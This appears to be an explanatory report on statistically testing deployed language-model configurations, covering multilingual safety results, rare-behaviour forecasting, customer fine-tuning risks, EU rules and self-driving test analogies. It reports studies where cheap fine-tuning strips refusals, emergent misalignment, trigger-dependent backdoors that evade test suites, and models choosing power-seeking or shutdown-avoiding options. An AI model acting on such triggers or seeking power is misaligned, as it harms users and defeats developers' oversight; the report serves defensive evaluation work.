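The developer can also run a predictive check, which simulates many sets of results from the fitted statistical model and compares them with the real ones to see whether the model could plausibly have produced them. With 32 configurations and 20 trials in each, a Beta(1, 99) prior produces at least one configuration with three or more failures about 12% of the time, but two or more such configurations less than 1% of the time. The check would therefore cast doubt on the prior if two configurations had three or more failures, but it could easily miss a single outlier.

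Retesting is the most direct remedy, since 300 new trials would easily distinguish a failure rate of 15% from one of 3.3%. But if 45 of those trials failed, applying the Beta(1, 99) prior would still lower the estimate from 15% to 11.5%. The developer should therefore publish the raw rate next to the pooled one and retest any configuration where the two are far apart.

Pooling also requires configurations that are plausibly similar. If only one has a payment tool, the others provide little evidence about improper payments. Customers' fine-tunes may also differ too much to pool.

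### Predicting an untested configuration

For a configuration with no trials, the developer can add up the baseline, factor effects and interactions. It has no results from which to estimate *u*ᵢ, so it has to allow for any value that the distribution makes plausible.

Suppose the sum corresponds to a failure rate of 2%, with a standard error of 0.3 on the log-odds scale, and τ is 0.8. An interval based only on the standard error runs from 1.1% to 3.5%. This describes the typical configuration with these settings, and any particular one may deviate from it. The standard deviation for a particular configuration is

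√(0.3² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.85,

and its 95% interval runs from 0.4% to 9.8%. Running more trials in other configurations can reduce the 0.3, but not the 0.8. Even if the developer knew every effect exactly, the interval would still run from about 0.4% to 8.9%. To narrow it much further, the developer has to test that configuration or find a factor that explains some of the deviations.

The largest test of this kind of prediction for safety was across languages. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, sent 315 prompts in each of 10 languages to 61 model configurations, ten times each, and collected 1.9 million responses. The configurations combined models from five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek) with different sampling settings. A language model classified the responses as safe or unsafe, and its labels matched those of two human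 raters on 93–97% of a sample of 300.

Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, which educational testers developed to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Their model is

P(safe) = logistic(*k*[(θ + δ) − (*h* + *l* + *g*)]).

The first bracket is the configuration's general safety, θ, plus an adjustment for the language, δ. The second is the sum of the prompt's hardness, *h*, the language's difficulty, *l*, and a gap, *g*, for that prompt in that language. The multiplier *k* measures how sharply a prompt separates safer configurations from less safe ones. The gaps have a horseshoe prior and play a similar role to *u*ᵢ.

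Zhang and colleagues tested the model's predictions by fitting it to part of the data and measuring its AUC on the rest. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen safe response above a randomly chosen unsafe one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Hidden data | Item response model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the results | 0.939 | 0.894, rate for each prompt and language |
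| One whole language | 0.875 | 0.500, rates specific to a language |
| One whole model family | 0.834 | 0.863, rate for each prompt and language |

The predictive model could estimate results in a new language because its data included every prompt and every configuration in other languages. It had no data on how safe a new model family was, and a simple table of average rates was more accurate there. Developers can therefore expect better predictions for a new combination of familiar settings than for a new model.

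The simple methods were easy to beat on a new language, because rates specific to a language can't help predict failures in one that is missing from the data. None of these methods used each prompt's average over the other nine languages. AUC also measures only ranking. If every predicted failure rate were half the true one, the AUC would be just as high, but the developer's incident forecasts would be far too low.

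The results also show why the developer should let the effect of each language vary by model. English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, although researchers had expected models to be least safe in languages with little training data. Across the 16 Grok configurations, 22.0% of responses were unsafe in English and 12.3% in Bengali. An estimate that assumed each language had the same effect on every model would miss this reversal.

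Some of the largest gaps probably came from faulty test cases. The largest was on a question about hot-wiring a car, which was mistranslated into Bengali as a question about warming one up. Zhang and colleagues found six severe mistranslations among the 50 most extreme gaps. A large gap is therefore a good reason to read the transcripts before concluding that a configuration is dangerous.

### The worst of thousands of untested configurations

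The interval of 0.4% to 9.8% applies to one configuration chosen in advance. The full grid has 32,400 configurations, excluding impossible combinations. If each had this interval and the intervals were well calibrated, we would still expect about 810 configurations to have failure rates above 9.8%.

The worst configuration's failure rate would be much higher. Suppose the settings of all 32,400 configurations predict a failure rate of exactly 2%, and the deviations are independent draws from a normal distribution with τ = 0.8. The largest of these draws is typically about 4.1 standard deviations above the mean. The worst configuration would then fail about 35% of the time, compared with 2% for the typical one.

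This figure is very sensitive to τ. The worst rate would be about 9% with τ = 0.4 and about 73% with τ = 1.2. The figure also assumes that the normal distribution still holds four standard deviations from the mean, and testing a few hundred configurations would provide almost no evidence of that. The developer can use the calculation to show that a low typical rate does not imply a low maximum, but shouldn't report 35% as a measurement.

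### Extrapolating from the highest measured rates

Extreme-value theory offers a way to estimate the maximum from the worst results alone. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied it to queries, and in one experiment to system prompts. They start with the probability *p* that a query or system prompt leads to the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score,

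ψ = −ln(−ln *p*).

Let *S*(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. In the upper tail, ln *S*(ψ) is often close to a straight line, *a*ψ + *b*. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. The score that one query in *n* exceeds is then

*Q*(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*.

For example, suppose that one system prompt in 100 has a failure rate above 1%, and one in 1,000 has a rate above 5%. Extending the line through these two points predicts that one in 10,000 exceeds 14% and one in 100,000 exceeds 28%.

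For the system prompt experiment, they generated 100,000 prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities. The model answered multiple-choice questions in which one option meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself. Using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability of choosing that option among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for a method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. When no tested prompt had reached 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the errors were 14 points for their method and 18 for the normal distribution.

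In tests of requests for instructions on making chemical and biological substances, the normal method underestimated the worst query 72% of the time and the straight-line method 34% of the time. This is another reason to distrust a maximum calculated from a normal distribution of deviations.

Jones and colleagues assume that the tested and untested queries come from the same distribution. A developer that applies the method to configurations should therefore choose the ones to test at random, rather than take them from a covering array or an adaptive search.

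*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecasts can be too high or too low if the tail curves, and far too low if the tests lack a rare, dangerous kind of input. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the method underestimated the highest probability of a response beginning with an offensive word for all eleven models tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

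For the shop, the missing kind might be a system prompt that tells the assistant never to turn a customer away. If one operator in 5,000 writes such a prompt, a random sample of 500 would probably contain none, and the line would reflect only ordinary prompts. To address this, Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model so that its tail is easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. But fine-tuning changes the model, so it doesn't help a developer that only wants to evaluate a finished one.

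The method also needs an accurate failure rate for each configuration. Jones and colleagues could read most of theirs from the probabilities the model assigned to particular words. An agent that makes several tool calls before paying a refund has no single probability to read, so the developer has to run repeated trials. Twenty trials can only give rates of 0%, 5%, 10% and so on, and the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be above the true rate for that configuration.

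Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), propose a more efficient way to estimate the risk of each query. They then calculate the chance that the worst of *n* new queries exceeds a threshold, using the formula for the chance of at least one failure in repeated trials. The same formula works for configurations. If one in 10,000 configurations fails more than 10% of the time, a random sample of 32,400 has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them.

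Some researchers avoid extrapolating. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), a study of how severe models' errors are, fits curves to the tails but describes them as summaries rather than calibrated forecasts. It calculates the expected number of severe errors per million queries from direct counts. A developer could similarly report measured rates as findings and label any extrapolated maximum as a forecast.

### Dividing a budget between configurations and trials

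With a fixed budget, the developer has to choose between testing more configurations and running more trials in each. Suppose it draws *K* configurations at random and runs *n* trials in each. Preparing a configuration costs *C* and a trial costs *c*, so the budget is

*B* = *K*(*C* + *cn*).

Let σ_B² be the variance of true failure rates between configurations, and σ_W² the average variance of a single trial within a configuration. The variance of the estimated average failure rate is

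*V* = (σ_B² + σ_W²/*n*)/*K*.

More trials per configuration reduce only the second term, while more configurations reduce both. Substituting *K* = *B*/(*C* + *cn*) gives

*V* = (*C* + *cn*)(σ_B² + σ_W²/*n*)/*B*.

Setting the derivative with respect to *n* to zero gives *c*σ_B² = *C*σ_W²/*n*², so the best number of trials per configuration is

*n* = √[(*C*/*c*) × (σ_W²/σ_B²)].

Suppose the mean failure rate is 2%, the standard deviation between configurations is 2 percentage points, and preparing a configuration costs as much as 50 trials. Then σ_B² = 0.0004 and σ_W² = 0.02 − 0.02² − 0.0004 = 0.0192, so

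*n* = √(50 × 0.0192/0.0004) ≈ 49.

A budget worth 9,600 trials pays for about 97 configurations at this size.

| Trials per configuration | Configurations | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 188 | 1.02 points |
| 25 | 128 | 0.30 points |
| 49 | 97 | 0.29 points |
| 100 | 64 | 0.30 points |
| 300 | 27 | 0.41 points |

Anything from 25 to 100 trials per configuration works almost as well, so a rough estimate of the variances from a pilot test is enough. If configurations differed less, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best number would be about 198. If preparation cost nothing, the developer should draw a new configuration for every trial.

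The formula is optimal for estimating the average failure rate, but not for finding the configuration with the highest rate. In 49 trials, a configuration that fails 5% of the time has an 8% chance of showing no failures, and one that fails 2% of the time has about a 2% chance of showing four or more. To find the worst configuration, the developer should treat these trials as only the first round of an adaptive search.

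## Dealing with customer fine-tuning

So far, operators have changed only the settings around the base model. Fine-tuning, for instance on the shop's old support chats, is harder to test than any other factor because it changes the model itself, has no finite list of levels, and usually happens after the developer has finished testing.

### What fine-tuning changes

Each training example contains a system prompt *s*, a user's message *u* and the answer *a* that the customer wants. As Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, set it out, training looks for a change Δθ to the model's weights θ that makes those answers more likely, by minimising

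−Σ log *p*(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ; θ + Δθ).

The sum covers only the customer's examples, but the model uses the changed weights for every request. Training on questions about deliveries can therefore change how the assistant treats a user who lies about who they are, and the formula does not limit that change.

If 1,000 customers each fine-tune the model, they add 43.2 million combinations to the grid of 43,200. Results from the base model may not apply to the fine-tuned versions. Each version is in effect another model, and Gringras found that the same scaffold can affect two models in opposite ways.

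### Safety loss from harmless data

Qi and colleagues tested whether ordinary training data could weaken a model's refusals. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on public datasets of instructions and answers, then sent each version 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the table shows how many received the worst score.

| Model and dataset | Before | After |
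|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2, LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The system prompt was the same before and after fine-tuning, so it can't explain the increases. The increases varied by category, and malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the more vulnerable. Deliberately harmful data did far more damage. Training on ten such examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%.

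Both models are now old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models. But researchers still treat the problem as unsolved. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety.

Fine-tuning can make a model safer or less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical fine-tunes with their base models. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its base model, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe, and the effect for MedGemma depended on the model's size. A developer therefore can't predict whether a customer's fine-tuning will improve or reduce safety just from knowing that the training data is medical.

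### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model to do one narrow thing badly could make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code and no warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell to 47.4%. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests showed no such change.

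Other kinds of bad data have the same effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the result with insecure code and extended it to incorrect advice. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, and they are also harder to notice when screening data.

The effect is less reliable in small models trained on mixed data. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six fine-tunes of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each trained half on bad advice and half on ordinary chat. Only one showed marked misalignment, at 18% (plus or minus 8 points).

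Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B by fine-tuning it on risky financial advice. About 40 examples of safe advice seemed to reverse it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths. A developer that repairs a fine-tune with a small set of good examples should therefore check that the repair lasts.

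Rao and colleagues also ran StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests, and saw no strong sign of the misalignment. Their explanation is that these models give harmful answers to harmless questions, while their answers to harmful questions stay largely the same. A test suite containing only requests that a model should refuse could therefore miss the problem.

### Two explanations and what they imply for testing

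One explanation is that the model learns to play a bad character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* traces the behaviour to features in the model that correspond to such characters. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) describes related work that found a shared "misalignment direction" in the model's internal activity. If every misaligned fine-tuned model shared that direction, a developer could check for it in each customer's model.

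Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They extracted the direction from models trained on different datasets and measured how similar the directions were on a scale from −1 to 1. The similarity averaged 0.77 between medical and financial advice but −0.04 between medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. A detector built from one bad fine-tune may therefore fail on another.

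Researchers have proposed that misalignment is strongest on prompts close to the training data. To test this, they measured the distance between each of 822 prompts and the centre of the training data, using the base model's internal activity. Across 12 pairings of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. They calculated this correlation from groups of up to 20 prompts, so predictions for a single prompt would be less accurate. Changing the format of the training data from advice to code, or the reverse, while keeping the content the same, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average.

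In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that the base model's internal activity partly predicts which questions will get misaligned answers after fine-tuning. Both explanations could be partly right, but the second is more useful for choosing tests. A developer that hosts the fine-tuning has the base model and the customer's data, so it can pick test prompts close to that data before training starts.

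### Misbehaviour that appears only with certain prompts

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the models eight general questions, such as how to make money quickly, with no system prompt and then with one that told the model to format its answer as a Python string.

| Insecure code in the data | GPT-4o, no system prompt | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, no system prompt | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
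|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The fine-tune and the system prompt interact strongly. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers even with the coding prompt. At 20% insecure code, fine-tuning adds at most 0.4 points without the coding prompt and 22.3 points with it, so the interaction is about 22 points. A developer that tested the fine-tuned model only without a system prompt, and the coding prompt only on the original model, would find almost no misaligned answers in either test.

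The trigger can be a topic instead of a format. GPT-4o fine-tuned on data that was one-fifth poisonous fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

Further training on good data reduced the problem but didn't remove it. After training on 10,000 helpful examples, the model previously trained on insecure code looked safe without a system prompt, but with the coding prompt it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time. A tester would need about 730 trials with that prompt for a 95% chance of seeing a misaligned answer.

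Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem requested or acceptable. It largely prevented misalignment in ordinary tests. But a system prompt similar to that instruction could bring the behaviour back, and in some cases a prompt with the opposite meaning could too. In one experiment, models trained on the same data with different random seeds showed the unwanted behaviour from 0% to 90% of the time under the same system prompt. A customer that repeats a training job may therefore get a model with different faults, so the developer should test the new model too.

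Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as small and artificial, and few customers would knowingly upload poisonous recipes. But a company's old code could well contain security flaws mixed in with good examples, as in the experiments. The developer should at least test each fine-tune with the system prompt that its customer will use.

### Six ways to deal with fine-tunes

| Procedure | Main cost | What it can miss |
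|---|---|---|
| Screen the training data | Inspecting customers' private data | Harmless-looking data that weakens safety |
| Run a fixed test suite on every fine-tune | Trials for every job | Failures under prompts outside the suite |
| Test a random sample of jobs | Trials for the sampled jobs | Any particular job left out |
| Test a panel of reference fine-tunes before release | Training and testing several models | Customer data unlike the panel's |
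| Keep safeguards outside the weights | Computing time, harmless replies blocked | Harm that looks like normal output |
| Restrict who may fine-tune | Turning away legitimate customers | Accidental damage by approved customers |

Screening works best on openly harmful data, but even then it depends on the tool. Qi and colleagues ran three moderation tools on 100 harmful answers, and the best flagged 27, while GPT-4 flagged all 100. But GPT-4 flagged none of ten other examples written to look innocent, and fine-tuning on those ten raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful-answer rate from 0% to 87.3%. Newer methods such as *DataShield* (2026) try to identify, before training begins, harmless-looking examples that would weaken safety. But deleting suspect examples may not be enough. *Correct, Don't Delete* cites work in which filtering out the top 10% of documents generally failed, and it studies supplying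 corrected answers instead.

A developer that runs the training can also add safety examples to every job. Adding 250 to 1,000 of them lowered the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on Alpaca from 31.8% to around 20–22%, still about four times the original rate.

A short test suite is enough to catch large increases in a model's failure rate. Suppose the developer sends 50 harmful requests to every fine-tuned model and flags any that fails on eight or more. If fine-tuning raised a model's failure rate from 5.5% to 31.8%, the developer would flag it more than 99% of the time. If the rate stayed at 5.5%, the developer would flag the model less than 1% of the time. Testing 1,000 fine-tuned models this way takes 50,000 trials, compared with 300,000 for a suite of 300 requests.

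The suite's contents matter as much as its length. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for auditing and repairing fine-tunes, uses several benchmarks because any one can be a poor guide to overall safety. The developer could combine requests that the model should refuse, ordinary questions that a misaligned model might answer harmfully, and prompts similar to the customer's data. Even a broad suite can miss a deliberately hidden trigger. Qi and colleagues built a model that gave the worst kind of answer to 4.2% of harmful requests without its trigger and 63.3% with it.

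Before release, the developer can get some evidence of how fine-tuning affects safety by testing a reference panel of fine-tuned versions of the new model. The developer might fine-tune it on support chats, computer code, medical questions, a general instruction set and a dataset with deliberate mistakes, using several seeds for each. The original model and the five datasets then form six levels of a fine-tuning factor, which the developer can test with different system prompts in a covering array or factorial design. If fine-tuning reduces safety much more than it did in the previous model's panel, the developer can delay offering fine-tuning on the new model. The five datasets are only examples of what customers upload, though, so good results on them don't bound the failure rate for a sixth.

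Safeguards outside the weights keep working however the customer trains the model. A classifier can block instructions for a cyberattack whichever version of the model wrote them, although its accuracy may fall if fine-tuning changes the model's style. It can't easily recognise an improper refund, because the message approving it looks like one approving a proper refund. The shop's payment software should therefore refuse any refund without a completed identity check.

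### Testing 60 jobs out of 1,000

Suppose customers submit 1,000 fine-tuning jobs in a month and the developer has 9,600 trials to test them. It can draw 60 jobs at random and run 160 trials on each. If none of the 60 fails, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that no more than about 5% of all the jobs would fail the same test, which means almost 50 of the 1,000 could still fail.

The bound covers only failures the test would detect. If a fine-tune has a failure rate of 1.9%, 160 trials have about a 95% chance of showing at least one failure. For a rate of 0.41%, like that of the repaired GPT-4o with the coding prompt, the chance is only 48%. Up to about 10% of jobs could have a failure rate that low without any of them showing up in the sample.

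Drawing jobs with equal probability also doesn't account for how much customers use each fine-tuned model. One model might handle half of all requests and still have only a 6% chance of being in the sample. Drawing jobs in proportion to their traffic would instead bound the share of requests that go to failing models.

Neither version covers a customer who tries to produce a failing model. That customer's job has a 94% chance of not being sampled, and other customers' results provide no evidence about what it contains. To deal with such a customer, the developer needs measures that apply to every job. Random sampling is better suited to checking how well those measures work on everyone else.

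### OpenAI's service and open weights

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. OpenAI's *Deprecations* states that organisations that had never used the platform lost access on 7 May 2026. Since 2 July, only organisations that have used a fine-tuned model within the previous 60 days have been able to start a new fine-tuning job. On 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will lose the ability to train new versions. The notice gives no reason for the change.

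Existing fine-tunes will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, so customers may connect them to new tools long after anyone last tested them. OpenAI also plans to shut down its evaluation platform on 30 November 2026, so operators will have to run their tests elsewhere.

OpenAI has published less about its checks on fine-tunes than about its tests of new models. Qi and colleagues report that OpenAI was already screening customers' training data in 2023, but the screening did not stop the researchers' own harmful examples. In early 2026, a customer reported that a fine-tuning job had failed during an automatic test of refusals, which suggests that OpenAI also tests at least some fine-tunes before customers can use them.

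A developer that releases a model's weights for download has far fewer options. Anyone can fine-tune the model on their own computers, so the developer can't screen the data, test the result, require safeguards or withdraw a faulty version. Most of its testing has to happen before release. It can test a version that never refuses as a worst case for dangerous capabilities, and use a reference panel to learn how ordinary fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour.

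### When a customer becomes legally responsible for the model

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document it. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider also has to evaluate it and reduce that risk. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

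If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

Almost no customer would meet the criterion. Suppose the original model was trained on 10 trillion tokens and the shop fine-tunes it on 6,000 chats of 500 tokens each, or 3 million tokens. For a model of a given size, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the shop would need about 3.3 trillion tokens to meet the criterion, about a million times more than it has. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers will become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

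If a modifier crosses the threshold, its duties cover only the modification, such as documenting the changes and the new training data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and meet the obligations for such models.

The guidelines' computing threshold is a poor guide to safety. Fine-tuning on ten examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, using a tiny fraction of the computing needed to reach the threshold. The Commission could still decide that a small fine-tune had significantly changed a model's systemic risk, because the threshold is only indicative and the guidelines aren't binding. But a customer who makes a model ruder, less honest or more willing to pay improper refunds will normally not become its provider.

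It isn't always clear who modified a model. When a customer fine-tunes through an API, the customer chooses the data, but the developer runs the training and keeps the weights. The Commission says this needs a case-by-case assessment and that control of the weights may be an important factor. A developer with a hosted service therefore shouldn't assume that responsibility for a fine-tune passes to the customer. The customer may have separate duties as the provider of the AI system it builds on the model, but meeting them wouldn't relieve the developer of its own.

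## Declaring the tested domain, as autonomous vehicle developers do

Companies that build self-driving cars can't test every combination of road, weather and traffic either, so they state the conditions in which a car may drive itself, test it in those conditions, and design it to stop or hand over control when those conditions no longer hold. A language model developer could likewise state which deployment configurations its tests cover and what happens outside them.

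### Operational design domains

An operational design domain is the set of operating conditions under which a driving automation system is specifically designed to function. This standard definition comes from J3016, a document by the engineering society SAE International. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) notes that the conditions can include limits on the environment, the location and the time of day. One example in Standardland's *ODD* is a driverless vehicle that operates only within a set area, in daylight and at up to 25 mph.

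The international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), sorts the conditions into three groups. The robotaxi domain below is invented, but its speed and daylight limits follow the Standardland example, and its rain limit follows a rain limit in the ISO standard.

| Group | Inside the domain | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Mapped streets in one district | Motorways, road works |
| Environmental conditions | Daylight, rain below 2.5 mm an hour | Night, snow, heavier rain |
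| Dynamic elements | Cars, cyclists and pedestrians, own speed up to 25 mph | Trams, own speed above 25 mph |

Under the ISO standard, a broad condition includes everything within it, so a company that lists "rain" without a limit is claiming that its car can handle a downpour. A domain can also include speed limits that depend on conditions, such as 70 km/h on dry roads and 40 km/h in rain. An AI developer could set similar limits for factors that interact, for example by allowing a payment tool only in short contexts.

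The area where a car operates may have conditions outside its domain, such as snow in a robotaxi's district. The car has to compare the conditions around it with its domain, and before it leaves the domain it must hand over control, switch to a more limited mode or bring itself to a safe stop. ISO calls for tests inside the domain, across its boundary and outside it, where the system should refuse to start.

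### From a scenario to a test

The domain determines which scenarios to test. ASAM, an automotive standards association, gives the examples of a city shuttle, whose domain may include cyclists and pedestrians, and a motorway system that works only in dry weather.

Testers describe scenarios at three main levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, a logical scenario gives each parameter a range, and a concrete scenario gives each parameter a value. PEGASUS, a German research project, helped popularise this approach. The project also organises scenarios in layers: the road, fixed structures such as signs, temporary changes such as road works, moving objects, weather and light, and digital information. Testers can use the layers to check whether they have missed a kind of condition.

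The logical scenario below comes from *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019). The concrete values are invented.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Functional | A pedestrian steps out from beside a parked car as the test car approaches |
| Logical | Test car at 10–30 m/s and up to 0.8 m from its lane centre, pedestrian at 1.5–6 m/s, five models of parked car, any colours |
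| Concrete | Test car at 15 m/s and 0.3 m from its lane centre, pedestrian at 2 m/s in black, second model of parked car in red |

To estimate a crash rate from such tests, a company also needs driving data that show how often each scenario occurs. If the car meets scenario *s* on average *e*ₛ times per mile and crashes with probability *p*ₛ, then

crashes per mile = Σ *e*ₛ*p*ₛ.

This is the usage-weighted rate with encounters per mile in place of shares of use. The company has to average *p*ₛ over speeds and positions in proportion to how often they occur on real roads. If a pedestrian steps out like this once every 10,000 miles and the car hits 0.1% of these pedestrians, the scenario adds one crash per 10 million miles.

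### Combining covering arrays with search

Two studies from Arizona State University and Toyota used a covering array to choose the first tests, then searched near the most promising ones. The first, *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018), simulated a car that relied on a camera to avoid a jaywalking pedestrian and other vehicles. The tests varied 16 parameters, including the colours of cars and clothes, fog, and the pedestrian's speed. Dividing the continuous parameters into levels gave about 31 billion combinations. A covering array of 47 tests included all 2,562 pairs of settings.

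Collisions were easy to find because the car's controller was simple, so the researchers looked for cases on the boundary, where the car barely touched or barely missed something. These cases help engineers see where safe behaviour ends. The researchers ran each method 20 times, with 200 simulations per run. The combined methods used 47 simulations for the array and the other 153 to vary speeds and positions around the tests closest to the boundary.

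On average, tests got closest to the boundary when the array was followed by simulated annealing, a search method that uses earlier results to choose the next test. The array followed by random variation came second, and purely random selection came last.

The 2019 study added radar and lidar to the simulated car, although its pedestrian scenario still used only the camera. Tuncali and colleagues ran 195 tests, which covered every combination of values for any three of the four parameters they considered most important and for any two of the rest. They checked three requirements, which concerned the whole car's behaviour, its sensors' performance, and sensor faults that cause the whole car to fail. The tests produced 67, 65 and 67 violations, respectively. Up to 300 more simulations per requirement, starting from tests that had narrowly passed, found another 5, 8 and 12.

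In this scenario, the array found most of the violations. But the car failed so often that few violations were left for search to find, and a better car might have passed all 195 tests. The failure rate of about a third also doesn't directly measure how often the car would fail on real roads, because the array is as likely to include extreme speeds as ordinary ones. Using that rate as *p*ₛ in the example above would give a crash every 29,000 miles instead of every 10 million.

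Some of the failures may have been unavoidable. The pedestrian crosses in front of the car when the car is 1.4 seconds away. At 30 m/s that is 42 m, but a car braking at 8 m/s² needs about 56 m to stop. In another scenario, where a vehicle runs a red light, the researchers counted only collisions linked to a sensor error, to avoid blaming the car for crashes it couldn't prevent. A refund test can also include unavoidable failures if an impostor supplies every correct identity detail.

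A language model developer could use the same two stages, first running an array over prompt types, tools and languages, then searching over context lengths near the worst results. The developer would need to repeat trials at each point, and someone would still have to choose the scenarios, which Tuncali and colleagues say designers must do from intuition about which situations are challenging.

### Why test driving was not enough

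Car companies turned to scenarios partly because deaths are too rare to measure by test driving. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no more deadly than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so

*n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

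This is the rule of three applied to miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving by the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't establish safety before release and that some uncertainty will remain even with other methods.

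*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. But Kalra and Paddock's 275 million figure doesn't use the normal distribution, and their 8.8 billion figure assumes about 96 deaths, which is enough for the normal approximation to be accurate.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has since reported about 271 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost the distance in the first calculation. This doesn't complete Kalra and Paddock's test, because the total is not a count of miles without a death. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance, too few for a precise comparison.

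The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. A count as small as 3 could be low by chance, but the reduction would still be at least about 85% if the estimate for human drivers is right.

The comparison depends on the accuracy of that human figure. In an earlier edition of the data, Waymo explains that it adjusts the human crash rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive, and excludes freeways. It also says that no perfect comparison exists, partly because people don't report many of their crashes. Waymo's own crash data come from reports that companies must file with the US road safety regulator under a standing order, which the regulator amended in 2025 to reduce paperwork. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars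 drive only on pre-mapped urban roads, so the results support a claim about Waymo's domain rather than about self-driving in general.

Results can also vary within a domain. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research group, studied about 50 million Waymo miles in four markets from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers overall, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin. Waymo's own data through December 2025 show 80% fewer injury crashes in Austin. The two Austin results cover different periods and kinds of crash, so both could be right.

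### Scenarios that nobody has listed

ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, divides scenarios into four groups by whether the company knows about them and whether they are hazardous. A company can test the known hazardous scenarios and fix what it finds. It also has to look for unknown hazardous ones, for example by driving on real roads and searching in simulation.

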